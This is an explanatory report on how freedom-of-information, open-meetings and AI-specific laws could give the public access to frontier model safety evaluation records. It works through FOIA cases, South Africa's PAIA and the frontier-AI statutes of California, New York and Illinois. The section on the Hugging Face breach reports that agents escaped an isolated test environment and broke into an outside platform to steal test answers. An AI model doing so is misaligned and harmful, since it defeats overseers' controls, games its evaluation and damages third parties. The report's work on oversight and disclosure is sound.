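# Freedom-of-information and open-meetings laws as models for disclosing frontier AI safety evaluations

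## How access laws work and what an AI safety evaluation leaves on file

A freedom-of-information law gives the public a right to obtain records that a government body holds. Requesters normally don't have to explain why they want the records, and the body must release them unless an exemption in the law applies. Open-meetings laws, often called sunshine laws, let the public watch official bodies discuss and vote. Legislators wrote both kinds of law for governments, mostly decades before private companies began to test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

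AI developers now run many tests on each frontier model, the industry's term for one of the most capable AI models of the day. The tests examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and whether it might evade the people supervising it. Developers rely on the results when deciding whether to release the model, and outsiders learn the results mainly from a report the developer writes. Access law is an obvious place to look for a right to see more. How much of it could apply to these evaluations depends on how the law works in practice and what records the tests produce.

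### Origins

Sweden passed the first access law in 1766, as part of a Freedom of the Press Act that opened most official documents to citizens. The United States passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agencies, in 1966. Its champion in Congress, John Moss, had once asked the government how many civil servants it had dismissed as suspected communists, and it would not tell him. Tom Blanton, under whose direction the National Security Archive at George Washington University has filed more than 75,000 requests, told that story in Barghouty and Sivertson's radio program *Is the Freedom of Information Act delivering on its promise* (2026). He also said that President Lyndon Johnson signed the bill reluctantly. Johnson crossed out a passage in the draft signing statement about democracy working best when people know what their government is doing, and wrote instead that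 people should have "all the information that the security of the nation will permit".

Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The amendments set response deadlines, required agencies to release the harmless parts of sensitive records, and let judges inspect classified files in private. Every US state and well over a hundred countries now have access laws.

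### One request from start to finish

If a federal agency has tested a new AI model for hacking ability, a journalist who wants to read the report can send the agency an access request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), describing the record closely enough for staff to find it. The request covers only agency records, which are records that a federal agency created or obtained and controls. The record must already exist, so nobody can use FOIA to make officials run another test or explain the last one. The agency may charge a fee. *Freedom of Information Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), lists three fee levels that depend on who is asking. Commercial requesters pay the most, and journalists usually pay little more than the cost of copies.

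Staff then search for the records. The U.S. Code defines a search as reviewing agency records, by hand or by machine, to locate those that answer the request. If the requester later challenges the search as inadequate, the agency must show that it made a good-faith effort using methods reasonably expected to find the records. A cursory search is much harder to defend if the request names the model, the rough date and the type of document.

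The agency has 20 working days to tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why. In unusual circumstances, such as a need to consult another agency, it can take ten more. The agency can send the records after this decision, which lawyers call a determination, but it must do so "promptly". According to FOIA Wiki's *Releasing Records*, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reads that as typically meaning within days or a few weeks. Many agencies miss the deadline for a determination. In FAS's *How Government Cuts Could Impact Your Right to Information*, the veteran requester Steven Aftergood praised the patent office for prompt replies and described agencies that let requests linger for a decade.

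An agency can refuse only on the grounds in nine exemptions, which appear in the U.S. Code in this order:

1. Properly classified information on national defense or foreign policy.
2. An agency's internal personnel rules and practices.
3. Information that another federal statute keeps secret.
4. Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information from a person or company.
5. Memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including advice and drafts that precede a decision.
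6. Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy.
7. Law-enforcement records, where release would cause one of six listed harms.
8. Reports on the examination and supervision of banks and other financial institutions.
9. Geological and geophysical information about wells.

Exemptions 1, 4 and 5 are the likely barriers to releasing the report on hacking ability. The agency may have classified the finding (Exemption 1), the developer may have supplied technical details in confidence (Exemption 4), and staff may have written a chapter of advice to their superiors (Exemption 5).

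In 2016 Congress added the foreseeable-harm test, under which an agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a court that now expects "a more particularized inquiry" into the harm. So the agency could not withhold the chapter of advice merely because it is advice, and would have to explain how releasing it would affect the candor of the people who write such chapters. In 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland told agencies to address the test in their final letters to requesters.

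The agency then redacts the records. Under the duty of segregability, it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Staff black out the rest and mark how much they removed and under which exemption, unless the marking would itself harm the interest that the exemption protects. In a 1993 case that the Department of Justice discusses in its guidance to agencies, the publisher of the *Army Times* wanted the results of Air Force surveys on working conditions, which are somewhat like a table of test scores. The Air Force had released some results and withheld others. The trial judge upheld the withholding without asking whether more could be released, and the D.C. Circuit reversed because the agency must show that nothing separable remains.

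A requester who is still unhappy has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and the agency then has another 20 working days to decide. After that the requester can sue in a federal district court, or sooner if the agency misses its deadlines. The judge considers the refusal afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency must justify what it withheld.

The requester still has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. Courts reduce this disadvantage by having the agency file a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which describes each withheld record and gives the grounds for withholding it. For someone seeking AI test results, the index can be useful even if the lawsuit fails, because it often reveals that a report exists, who wrote it and when.

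### Requests, meetings, publication and reporting

Public debate about "disclosure" of AI safety tests often confuses four legal instruments. One is the access request just described, in which a member of the public picks the record and officials decide case by case whether to release it. Another is the open-meetings law, which gives the public access to meetings rather than documents. The main federal one, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, covers agencies led by a board or commission. Someone attending a meeting may hear members argue over a report without being able to read it.

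A standing publication duty requires an institution to publish specified information without waiting for a request. FOIA imposes two such duties in addition to giving people the right to request records. Agencies must print certain rules and notices in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and must make other material, including final opinions and policy statements, available for inspection online. A reporting duty requires a company to give information to its regulator, but the public may see none of it.

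One statute can use more than one of these instruments. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks (publication) and to notify the state of critical safety incidents (reporting). When a news story says AI companies "must disclose" their safety tests, the kind of disclosure depends on who receives them. The instruments can also work in sequence, since a report filed with a regulator may become a record that someone else can request.

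### What an evaluation leaves on file

"The evaluation" of a frontier model is really a stack of documents. An evaluation record is any document that the testing produces, and the stack usually includes eight kinds. The right-hand column below shows how much of each the public can see in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report of more than 200 pages that the company published on September 1 with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (They are one model with two levels of safeguards.)

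| Evaluation record | What it holds | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and thresholds | The risks to test for, and the results that would call for stronger protection | Definitions of the thresholds and some numerical benchmarks |
| Test items | The questions, tasks and attack prompts | Descriptions of the weapons-related tests, without the items |
| Transcripts | What the model wrote and did in each test | Mostly summaries and rates |
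| Scores | Graded results | Averages, and some individual experts' ratings |
| Tests of safeguards | Attempts to get past refusals and filters | Methods in outline, and overall results |
| Outside testers' reports | Findings by people who do not work for the developer | Anthropic's account of them |
| Internal decision memo | The advice on which executives approve or delay a release | The conclusion and the main reasons |
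| System card | The developer's public report | All of it |

Anthropic is unusually open about its thresholds. It defines its first chemical and biological threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It also gives benchmarks for particular tests. On two long virology tasks, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology exam with images, experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. Anthropic says the model may have crossed the first threshold, and it applies the matching protections.

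However, no published formula turns these numbers into a verdict. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of a second, higher threshold, at which a model could stand in for scarce world-class specialists, after weighing test results against weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment. It says it holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". The company has since released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, with a similarly structured card, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that readers cannot tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". An internal document in which the company states that number, or concedes that there isn't one, would be among the most useful records an access right could make public.

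Anthropic had experts rate the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4 and published the meaning of each grade. The biologists' median was 2, which meant the information would save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic also reported that two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

Outside readers usually cannot see the test questions, and developers have two good reasons to withhold them. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and some questions are close to instructions for causing harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Publishing those results would ruin the test. Developers are more open when a leak would do less harm. Anthropic's appendix,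 for example, includes the questions it asks its models about their own welfare.

Transcripts are probably the bulkiest part of the file and among the least visible. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that the new model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Finding out what the monitors flagged, or did not flag, requires the transcripts. Six days after publication, OpenAI added some excerpts of the model's reasoning to illustrate one category of misbehavior.

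Outside testers' reports let readers check the developer's account against someone else's. Anthropic states that findings by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, are consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research is low. One reason Anthropic gave in the September card was that it had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. In November METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz used that figure to dispute Anthropic's conclusion about the successor model, which would have been hard to do with only the company's paraphrase. Some outside testers are also public bodies. For instance, the Astra card's contents list includes evaluations that OpenAI credits to the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government.

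The internal decision memo stays inside the company. Anthropic's nearest public substitute is a periodic risk report covering all its models, and the company released the August 2026 edition with redactions. Anthropic made the redactions itself, and a reader who thinks it removed too much cannot appeal as a FOIA requester can.

Even the system card changed after publication. In September, OpenAI corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted and removed a chart it thought confusing. To its credit, it logged both changes, but a requester studying what the company knew at launch would want the first version.

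Developers sometimes publish even the most alarming conclusion in an evaluation file. In the opening lines of the Astra card, OpenAI announced a dangerous-capability finding, which is a test result on whether a model can materially help with serious harm. The company said the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An access right would therefore reveal less about headline findings than about the evidence and reasoning behind them.

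### Three questions for any request

Whether the public can get that evidence depends first on who holds the record. FOIA applies to agencies, and the developers are private companies, so it doesn't cover a transcript that never leaves Anthropic's servers. Some information does reach the government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company previewed the models' capabilities to the US government before the June launch. If officials kept slides or took notes, the public may be able to request them.

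The records that would add most to a system card are also the ones a holder can often withhold under exemptions. The holder may claim national security or trade secrecy for test items and transcripts, an agency's own memo on a model would usually fall under Exemption 5, and individual testers may have a privacy interest in their names. The foreseeable-harm and segregability requirements limit each of these claims, and a law that copied the exemptions without those limits would give a much weaker right of access.

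Even an agency that meets every deadline may not release records until after the next version of a model is out. Suppose an agency received a request on September 1, 2026, the day Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1. With the ten-day extension, the agency's determination would have been due on October 15. If the requester had appealed that same day, the decision on the appeal would have been due on November 13. Anthropic released the next version of the model on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

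## Deciding whose records the right covers

FOIA covers only agency records, so a requester can learn about a company's testing only from the copies and notes that have reached the government. A legislature can extend the right to records held by private parties, and several have done so in quite different ways.

### The agency-record test

The US Supreme Court settled a dispute in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that will be familiar to anyone who has tried to check a system card. Private physicians had used about $15 million in federal grants to study more than 1,000 diabetic patients, each for five to eight years. They reported that a common drug, tolbutamide, raised the risk of death from cardiovascular disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to put warnings on drugs of that type. Doctors who doubted the finding asked the research group for the raw data, about 55 million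 records. The group refused, so the doctors sent FOIA requests to the government.

The requesters argued that the data were agency records because federal money and supervision had produced them, because the funding agency had a right to demand them, and because the FDA had relied on the results. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments by seven votes to two. Congress had left grant recipients out of FOIA's definition of an agency, and the law doesn't extend to "records which merely could have been obtained". An agency's reliance on a document doesn't make it an agency record unless the agency has created or obtained it.

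Withholding the data did make the study less persuasive to the FDA. When the agency ordered a related drug off the market, its commissioner agreed with a hearing judge that the missing data cast "considerable doubt" on the study's conclusions, and based the order mainly on other evidence. A regulator can likewise give less weight to an AI developer's test results when nobody outside the company can check them.

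Justice William Brennan, in dissent, would have asked how important a record was to a government decision and how closely the government was involved in the work, including whether an agency prompted, paid for or supervised it. This test would also be unlikely to cover an evaluation that a developer runs on its own initiative, but it would be much more likely to cover one that a regulator orders before approving a release. The test is therefore useful to a legislator even though the majority did not adopt it.

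Nine years later the US Supreme Court explained in *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) what happens when an outsider's document does reach an agency. A publisher wanted copies of the tax rulings that federal courts routinely sent to the Justice Department. The department objected that courts are not agencies. The justices replied that the author's status doesn't matter, and set out a test with two parts:

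1. The agency must have created or obtained the record.
2. The agency must control the record when the request arrives, meaning that it came to hold the record "in the legitimate conduct of its official duties".

A document does not become an agency record just because it is in the agency's offices. Henry Kissinger's notes of phone calls he made as a White House adviser did not become State Department records when he moved them to his office there, because the department never controlled or used them. If a requester and an agency disagree about whether something is an agency record, the agency has to prove that it isn't.

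### Four ways an evaluation can reach the government

If OpenAI sends an agency its full report on a model's hacking ability and officials use it in their work, the report becomes an agency record. FOIA then applies, though OpenAI can still ask the agency to withhold parts as confidential commercial information. The requester's main worry is timing, because the agency must still hold the report when the request arrives. Federal records law limits what officials may destroy, but an agreement to return a borrowed report after a week could leave the public with nothing to request.

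A company that fears leaks might instead let officials read the report on its own system without letting them download it. In *Forsham*, the US Supreme Court held that an agency does not obtain a record just by having a right of access that it never uses. The Court declined to say what does count as obtaining one, but the facts of the case offer some guidance. The funding agency had hired the Biometric Society, a scientific body, to assess the study under a contract that gave the society direct access to the raw data. The society read some of the data but passed none on, and the Court did not treat the agency as having obtained them. FDA auditors later copied a small sample, and the FDA eventually handed over what they had copied, abstracted or taken back to government premises.

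A company's report probably stays outside FOIA if an official only reads it, but the official's own notes and screenshots are agency records. The format makes little difference. The US Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, a newsletter for agency staff, cites a ruling that a film about tuna fishing was a record, so a screen recording should count too. The best things to request after a viewing session are the notes, the follow-up emails and any memo to a superior.

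The simplest case is a test that an agency runs itself. The agency writes the plan, prompts, scores and report, all of which are agency records. But if the agency tests the model through the developer's servers, its transcripts contain only what the developer's system sent back. The developer may hold fuller logs of the same session, including reasoning that the testers never saw, and those logs belong to the developer.

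Tests by contractors are harder to classify. The justices in *Forsham* contrasted grants, which support someone else's work, with procurement contracts, through which an agency buys something for the government's own use. A report that a contractor delivers to an agency is plainly an agency record, but the transcripts the contractor keeps may not be. FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA* quotes a definition that includes information a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management", which describes a data-storage firm better than a testing firm. But in *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit treated survey data held by a contractor as agency records because the department had closely controlled the collection and analysis. An agency that wants the public to have access should state in the contract that it owns the transcripts.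 If the developer hires the tester, FOIA doesn't cover the tester's files.

In *Forsham*, the Court also left open whether FOIA covers a record that the law requires an agency to collect but that the agency never collected. A legislator drafting a reporting duty for AI developers can avoid both this problem and the view-only problem by requiring the developer to deliver a copy and the agency to keep it.

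### How lawmakers and courts have reached private holders

Congress partly reversed *Forsham* in 1998. In response to a fight over the data behind new air-pollution limits, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a provision to a spending act that required the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available through FOIA. The budget office read this provision, known as the Shelby Amendment, narrowly. Its 1999 rule covers data behind published findings, and only if the government used those findings in developing an action with the force of law. It excludes drafts, peer reviews and trade secrets. Where the rule applies, the agency must get the data from the researcher, which the Court had refused to order in *Forsham*.

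Some US state courts ask whether the private body holding the records is the "functional equivalent" of a public agency, rather than looking at who funded a particular study. Connecticut's supreme court set out the usual factors in a 1980 case about a privately run academy that served as a town's high school: whether the body performs a governmental function, how much public money it receives, how far the government is involved in it or regulates it, and whether the government created it. Tennessee's supreme court used a similar approach in 2002 to open the records of a nonprofit that arranged subsidized child care and drew nearly all its revenue from the state. In 2017, Washington's supreme court declined to extend the state's public-records law to the nonprofit that runs Seattle's zoo. The results are hard to predict, and a requester may have to sue to find out whether a body is covered.

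The European Union's rules on environmental information led to a comparable dispute over England's privately owned water companies. A conservation group, Fish Legal, and a private citizen asked the companies about pollution discharges, clean-up work and sewer capacity. According to ELAW's case summary, *Fish Legal v. Information Commissioner*, the companies refused and then disclosed the information during the litigation, but the EU Court of Justice still ruled on the legal question in December 2013. It held that a private company is a public authority if national law gives it special powers beyond those available under ordinary private law. A company also counts if it provides public services relating to the environment under such close state control that it has no real autonomy.

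In 2015 the Upper Tribunal applied that ruling in *Fish Legal v Information Commissioner* and found that the water companies qualified because of their special powers, which include compulsory purchase of land. The whole dispute lasted nearly six years, according to Ravi Randhawa, a lawyer at Gowling WLG.

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 goes further by defining "information" to include anything about a private body that a public authority can lawfully access under another statute. If an inspector could demand a document, a citizen can request it through the inspector's office, even if the inspector never asked for it. In a 2013 case about cooperative societies in Kerala, India's supreme court said that the societies were not public authorities, but that the official who supervised them could gather information from them to answer a request, as far as the law on cooperatives allowed.

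South Africa lets people request records directly from a company, without going through an official. Its constitution gives everyone a right to information that another person holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right, and the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA) puts this into practice. The requester sends the company a form that names the right and explains why the record is "required" to exercise or protect it. The company has 30 days to answer, which it can extend once by up to 30 more, and it can refuse on listed grounds such as commercial harm. People who request government records under the same act don't have to show a need. Parliament covered companies because, according to the act's preamble, government under apartheid had produced a secretive culture in private bodies as well as public ones.

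### The steelworks and its Master Plan

For decades, people in Steel Valley, a community beside the Vanderbijlpark steelworks south of Johannesburg, said that the plant was polluting their air, soil and groundwater. The owner, Iscor, denied responsibility, but from 2000 it had consultants measure the pollution. By 2003 they had produced an Environmental Master Plan of more than 7,000 pages. Melissa Fourie, who runs the law clinic that later represented local communities, writes in *Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance claim court victory* that Iscor had undertaken to share the plan with them but gave them only a summary. The plan and the dispute then passed to Iscor's successor, ArcelorMittal South Africa.

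In December 2011 the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, which campaigns for communities around the plant, used PAIA to ask for the Master Plan and any progress reports on it. Two months later it asked for ten sets of records about a site in Vereeniging where the company had dumped hazardous waste, including inspection reports, enforcement notices and letters between the company and its regulators. It had tried and failed to get the documents from the regulators. On the form, the group cited the constitutional right to an environment that does not harm people's health. It also cited three statutes, because it wanted to check that the company was obeying them.

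ArcelorMittal's lawyers asked how the group had learned of the plan's "alleged existence", although the company had discussed it in annual reports. In April 2012 they refused both requests, saying that the group had not identified a right it was entitled to protect. In court the company called the requests a "fishing expedition" and accused the group of setting itself up as a parallel regulator. It also argued that its own Master Plan was an outdated draft and that the consultants had used worst-case standards. For example, one study described the chloride in the groundwater as harmful although the level met South Africa's standard for drinking water.

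In September 2013, the High Court ordered the company to hand over the records, as Engineering News reported in *AMSA ordered to hand over documents to Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance*. The company appealed, but five judges of the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa ruled against it in November 2014 in *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance* (2014).

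The judges read "required" as "reasonably required" in the circumstances. The group met that standard because it had named real rights and statutes, and because the company was a major polluter whose activities affected the public. The judges did not accept that the plan's age or errors made it irrelevant. They held that old measurements are valuable as a baseline and that outsiders could examine the alleged flaws, at least some of which seemed to lie in the consultants' conclusions rather than the data. But they repeated a caution from an earlier case that courts should not force companies to open their books over alleged minor errors.

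An AI developer could easily make ArcelorMittal's argument about tests on a model it has since replaced, and the answer would be much the same. Without the old scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much more dangerous the new model is, or whether the developer's earlier reassurances were sound.

The company handed over the records in December 2014, three years after the first request, and the group made the Master Plan public in July 2015. Fourie, Hugo and Löser described its contents in *Steel giant’s environmental records exposed*. The consultants had found heavy metals and other contaminants in the soil and groundwater, and risks to health that were "generally unacceptable" even for some distance outside the plant. They expected the groundwater to take several decades to improve significantly. Mark Chernaik, a scientist who reviewed the studies for the communities, noticed detectable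 cadmium in the groundwater samples and said the consultants should have made it a main focus, a criticism that would have been hard to make from a summary.

ArcelorMittal South Africa released its own commentary with the records. In its *Vanderbijlpark Works Environmental Summary Report 2014* (2014), it asked readers to call the documents risk assessments instead of master plans. It said that some conclusions were factually wrong, conceded that others were right, and listed what it had cleaned up since. AI developers who worry that the public will misread raw test results could also publish commentary with them.

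The disclosure's practical effects are harder to determine. The company later admitted in a plea deal that it had exceeded hydrogen sulphide limits, and a court ordered it to pay R3.63 million for air-monitoring equipment, according to the South African Government's *Minister Barbara Creecy on fighting Air Pollution*. It is unclear whether the released records contributed to that prosecution.

### Which route would reach an AI developer

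| Route | What brings a record within the right | What it would open at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA's agency-record test | An agency created or obtained the record and controls it | Only the copies that reach an agency |
| Shelby Amendment | A federal award paid for the data, and the government used the published findings in a binding action | Almost nothing, since developers pay for their own tests |
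| Functional equivalence | The holder closely resembles a public agency | Probably nothing, though it might cover a private tester that a state funds to certify models |
| *Fish Legal* | The holder has special legal powers or is under close state control, and the information is environmental | Nothing, unless the state gives developers such powers or takes control of them |
| India's act | A public authority can lawfully demand the information | Whatever a regulator has power to demand |
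| South Africa's act | The requester reasonably requires the record to exercise or protect a right | Any record for which the requester can show that need |

Only the Indian and South African rules would open a developer's own files to any significant extent. An Indian-style rule covers the records a regulator can demand, so it would add nothing where no regulator can demand evaluation records. A South African requester doesn't depend on a regulator but has to connect the record to a right, and for AI that connection is often weaker than it was in Steel Valley. A hospital could plausibly argue that it needs the results of hacking tests to protect its patients' privacy. Someone with a general fear of engineered pandemics would struggle to show that one virology score is reasonably required to protect their rights. A legislature could remove this difficulty by naming evaluation records in the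 statute and letting anyone request them, but the exemptions would then be the company's only protection.

Companies would object first to the cost. The justices in *Forsham* had the same concern, noting that the funding institute alone had some 18,000 research grants outstanding and that whoever held the records would have to do most of the searching. A developer's transcripts could be just as unmanageable. But the cost depends mostly on which records the law covers. A final report, a table of thresholds and a decision memo are easy to find, and the law could limit requests for transcripts to a sample. It could also make requesters pay for them. The rule under the Shelby Amendment lets an agency bill the requester for the full extra cost of obtaining the data, including the researcher's costs. High fees would shut out many of the people the right is meant for, so they suit bulk requests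 better than requests for a named report.

Competitors are a more serious worry, because businesses use access rights that campaigners have won. After the *Fish Legal* rulings, property-search firms sued water companies over what they had paid for drainage and water-supply reports. They argued in *Surrey Searches Ltd and Others v Northumbrian Water Ltd* that everything in the reports was environmental information. The claim covered thousands of purchases. A rival AI company would be at least as keen to read a developer's test methods.

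Screening requesters, as South Africa's form does, protects a company very little from its rivals. A wish to catch up with a competitor is not a right, so it does not entitle a rival to records, but the rival can read them once someone else has obtained them and made them public. The Vaal group's copy of the Master Plan, for example, is in public archives, where any other steelmaker can read it. A drafter should rely instead on the exemption for trade secrets, which applies to the document whoever asks for it.

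A right to company records also needs an enforcer. In South Africa, the Information Regulator's *PAIA 2024 25 Final Annual Assessment Report* (2026) found moderate compliance with the Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA) among private bodies and low compliance among public ones. In June 2026, the regulator announced that it had ordered the mining company Sibanye Stillwater to set aside its refusal to release five years of compliance reports on two platinum mines (Information Regulator, 2026). But the regulator has little leverage if a company ignores such an order. It cannot impose a fine under PAIA and has to lodge a criminal complaint, as Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026) explains. It wants Parliament to let it release the records itself if a company has not complied within 180 days.

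The hardest objection to answer is that many companies are based in other countries. In 2024 the Campaign for Free Expression, a South African group, used the country's Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA) to ask four technology companies for documents about election disruption on their platforms. X replied that South African law had no jurisdiction over it, according to an opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2024). Google offered some information informally, but none of the four supplied the documents. Meta had an office and staff in the country but argued that its head office and data were abroad. The regulator rejected that argument after a preliminary investigation, according to the Press Council's *Investigation launched into Meta’s attempt to avoid South African law* (2024).

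The question was still open fifteen months later. Mawson (2025) reported in *SA's information watchdog takes on 'Big Tech'* that Google and Meta were refusing a similar request from another complainant, and that the regulator had sought a legal opinion on its powers over companies registered offshore.

Most countries would be in South Africa's position, because the leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China. A US law covering private holders would avoid the problem for American companies. Legislatures elsewhere could let developers sell a frontier model only if they appoint a local representative who holds copies of the evaluation records. Requesters could then ask the representative for the records, and a court could order the representative to release them.

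## What developers must give regulators, and what the public may then request

A reporting duty avoids the problem that defeated the doctors in *Forsham* because it puts a copy of the record in government files. But the three US states that regulate frontier models each exempted most of the new filings from the state's access law in the same statute that created them. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely on their general access laws, which give a requester more grounds to argue for disclosure.

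### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release them. Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these summaries in a system card. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage,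 in a single incident.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to do what the leading ones already did. California Assembly staff pointed out in their analysis of the bill that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction, give a reason where they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve the redactions. The state doesn't routinely receive the unredacted version, so the public usually can't get it through an access request.

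Even so, publication has let outsiders check a developer's conduct against its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, did this for OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's allegation that the model had reached the framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against a model going rogue. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make its allegation from public documents, but the best evidence for settling it is probably an internal decision memo, which SB 53 does not require anyone to publish or file.

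Two kinds of company record go only to the state. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Both filings go through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use to report an incident, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

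SB 53 exempts both kinds of filing, along with reports from whistleblowers, from the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers the whole report, however old or harmless, and lacks FOIA's foreseeable-harm test and segregability requirement. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access. They did so in one sentence, explaining that the filings might contain details that would endanger people or hamper an emergency response if disclosed. That is a good reason to withhold the passages containing such details, but a poor one to withhold the rest or to keep a report secret years after the developer has fixed the problem.

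A requester can still seek related records, because the exemption names only the reports. Useful requests would cover the number and dates of filings, the letters in which developers set their own schedules, and the Office's correspondence about filings that were late or lacked detail. The Office could try to withhold these under the Public Records Act's general balancing test, but it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in release.

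### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these laws led to no filing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

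*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the breach might not have to be reported. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think each element is arguable and the increased risk is the hardest to show, since the breach injured nobody and cost little. They object that a regulator often needs the report to find out whether these conditions are met.

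Even when a developer must report an incident, the state might learn very little. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena listed what an investigator would want to know about the breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach from earlier incidents.

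The public learned some of this, but OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine. It let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, review only 18 days of activity ending on July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine the extent of the company's security failures or how well it had responded.

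The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, set out recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature adopts them but leaves the Public Records Act exemption alone, the state will learn much more about frontier models while the public may learn little.

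### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's publication and redaction rules, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires frameworks to describe the company's methods "in detail".

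The filings go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Unlike its Californian counterpart under SB 53, that office can share internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports, with other government bodies. It can also consider adding publication requirements by rule, which could give New Yorkers access to more evaluation records without a new statute.

The amendment removed a valuable record-keeping duty. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the earlier version would have required developers to keep their tests and results, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. A right of access to evaluation records is worth much less if developers don't have to keep them.

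New York's exemption from its Freedom of Information Law also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use assessments filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover the office's own copies. That argument would probably fail, because another clause exempts any copy the office sends to a different agency, and a court would find it hard to believe that legislators meant to protect those copies but not the originals.

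On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, as Dougherty (2026) reported. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and accurate statements, and may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with redactions.

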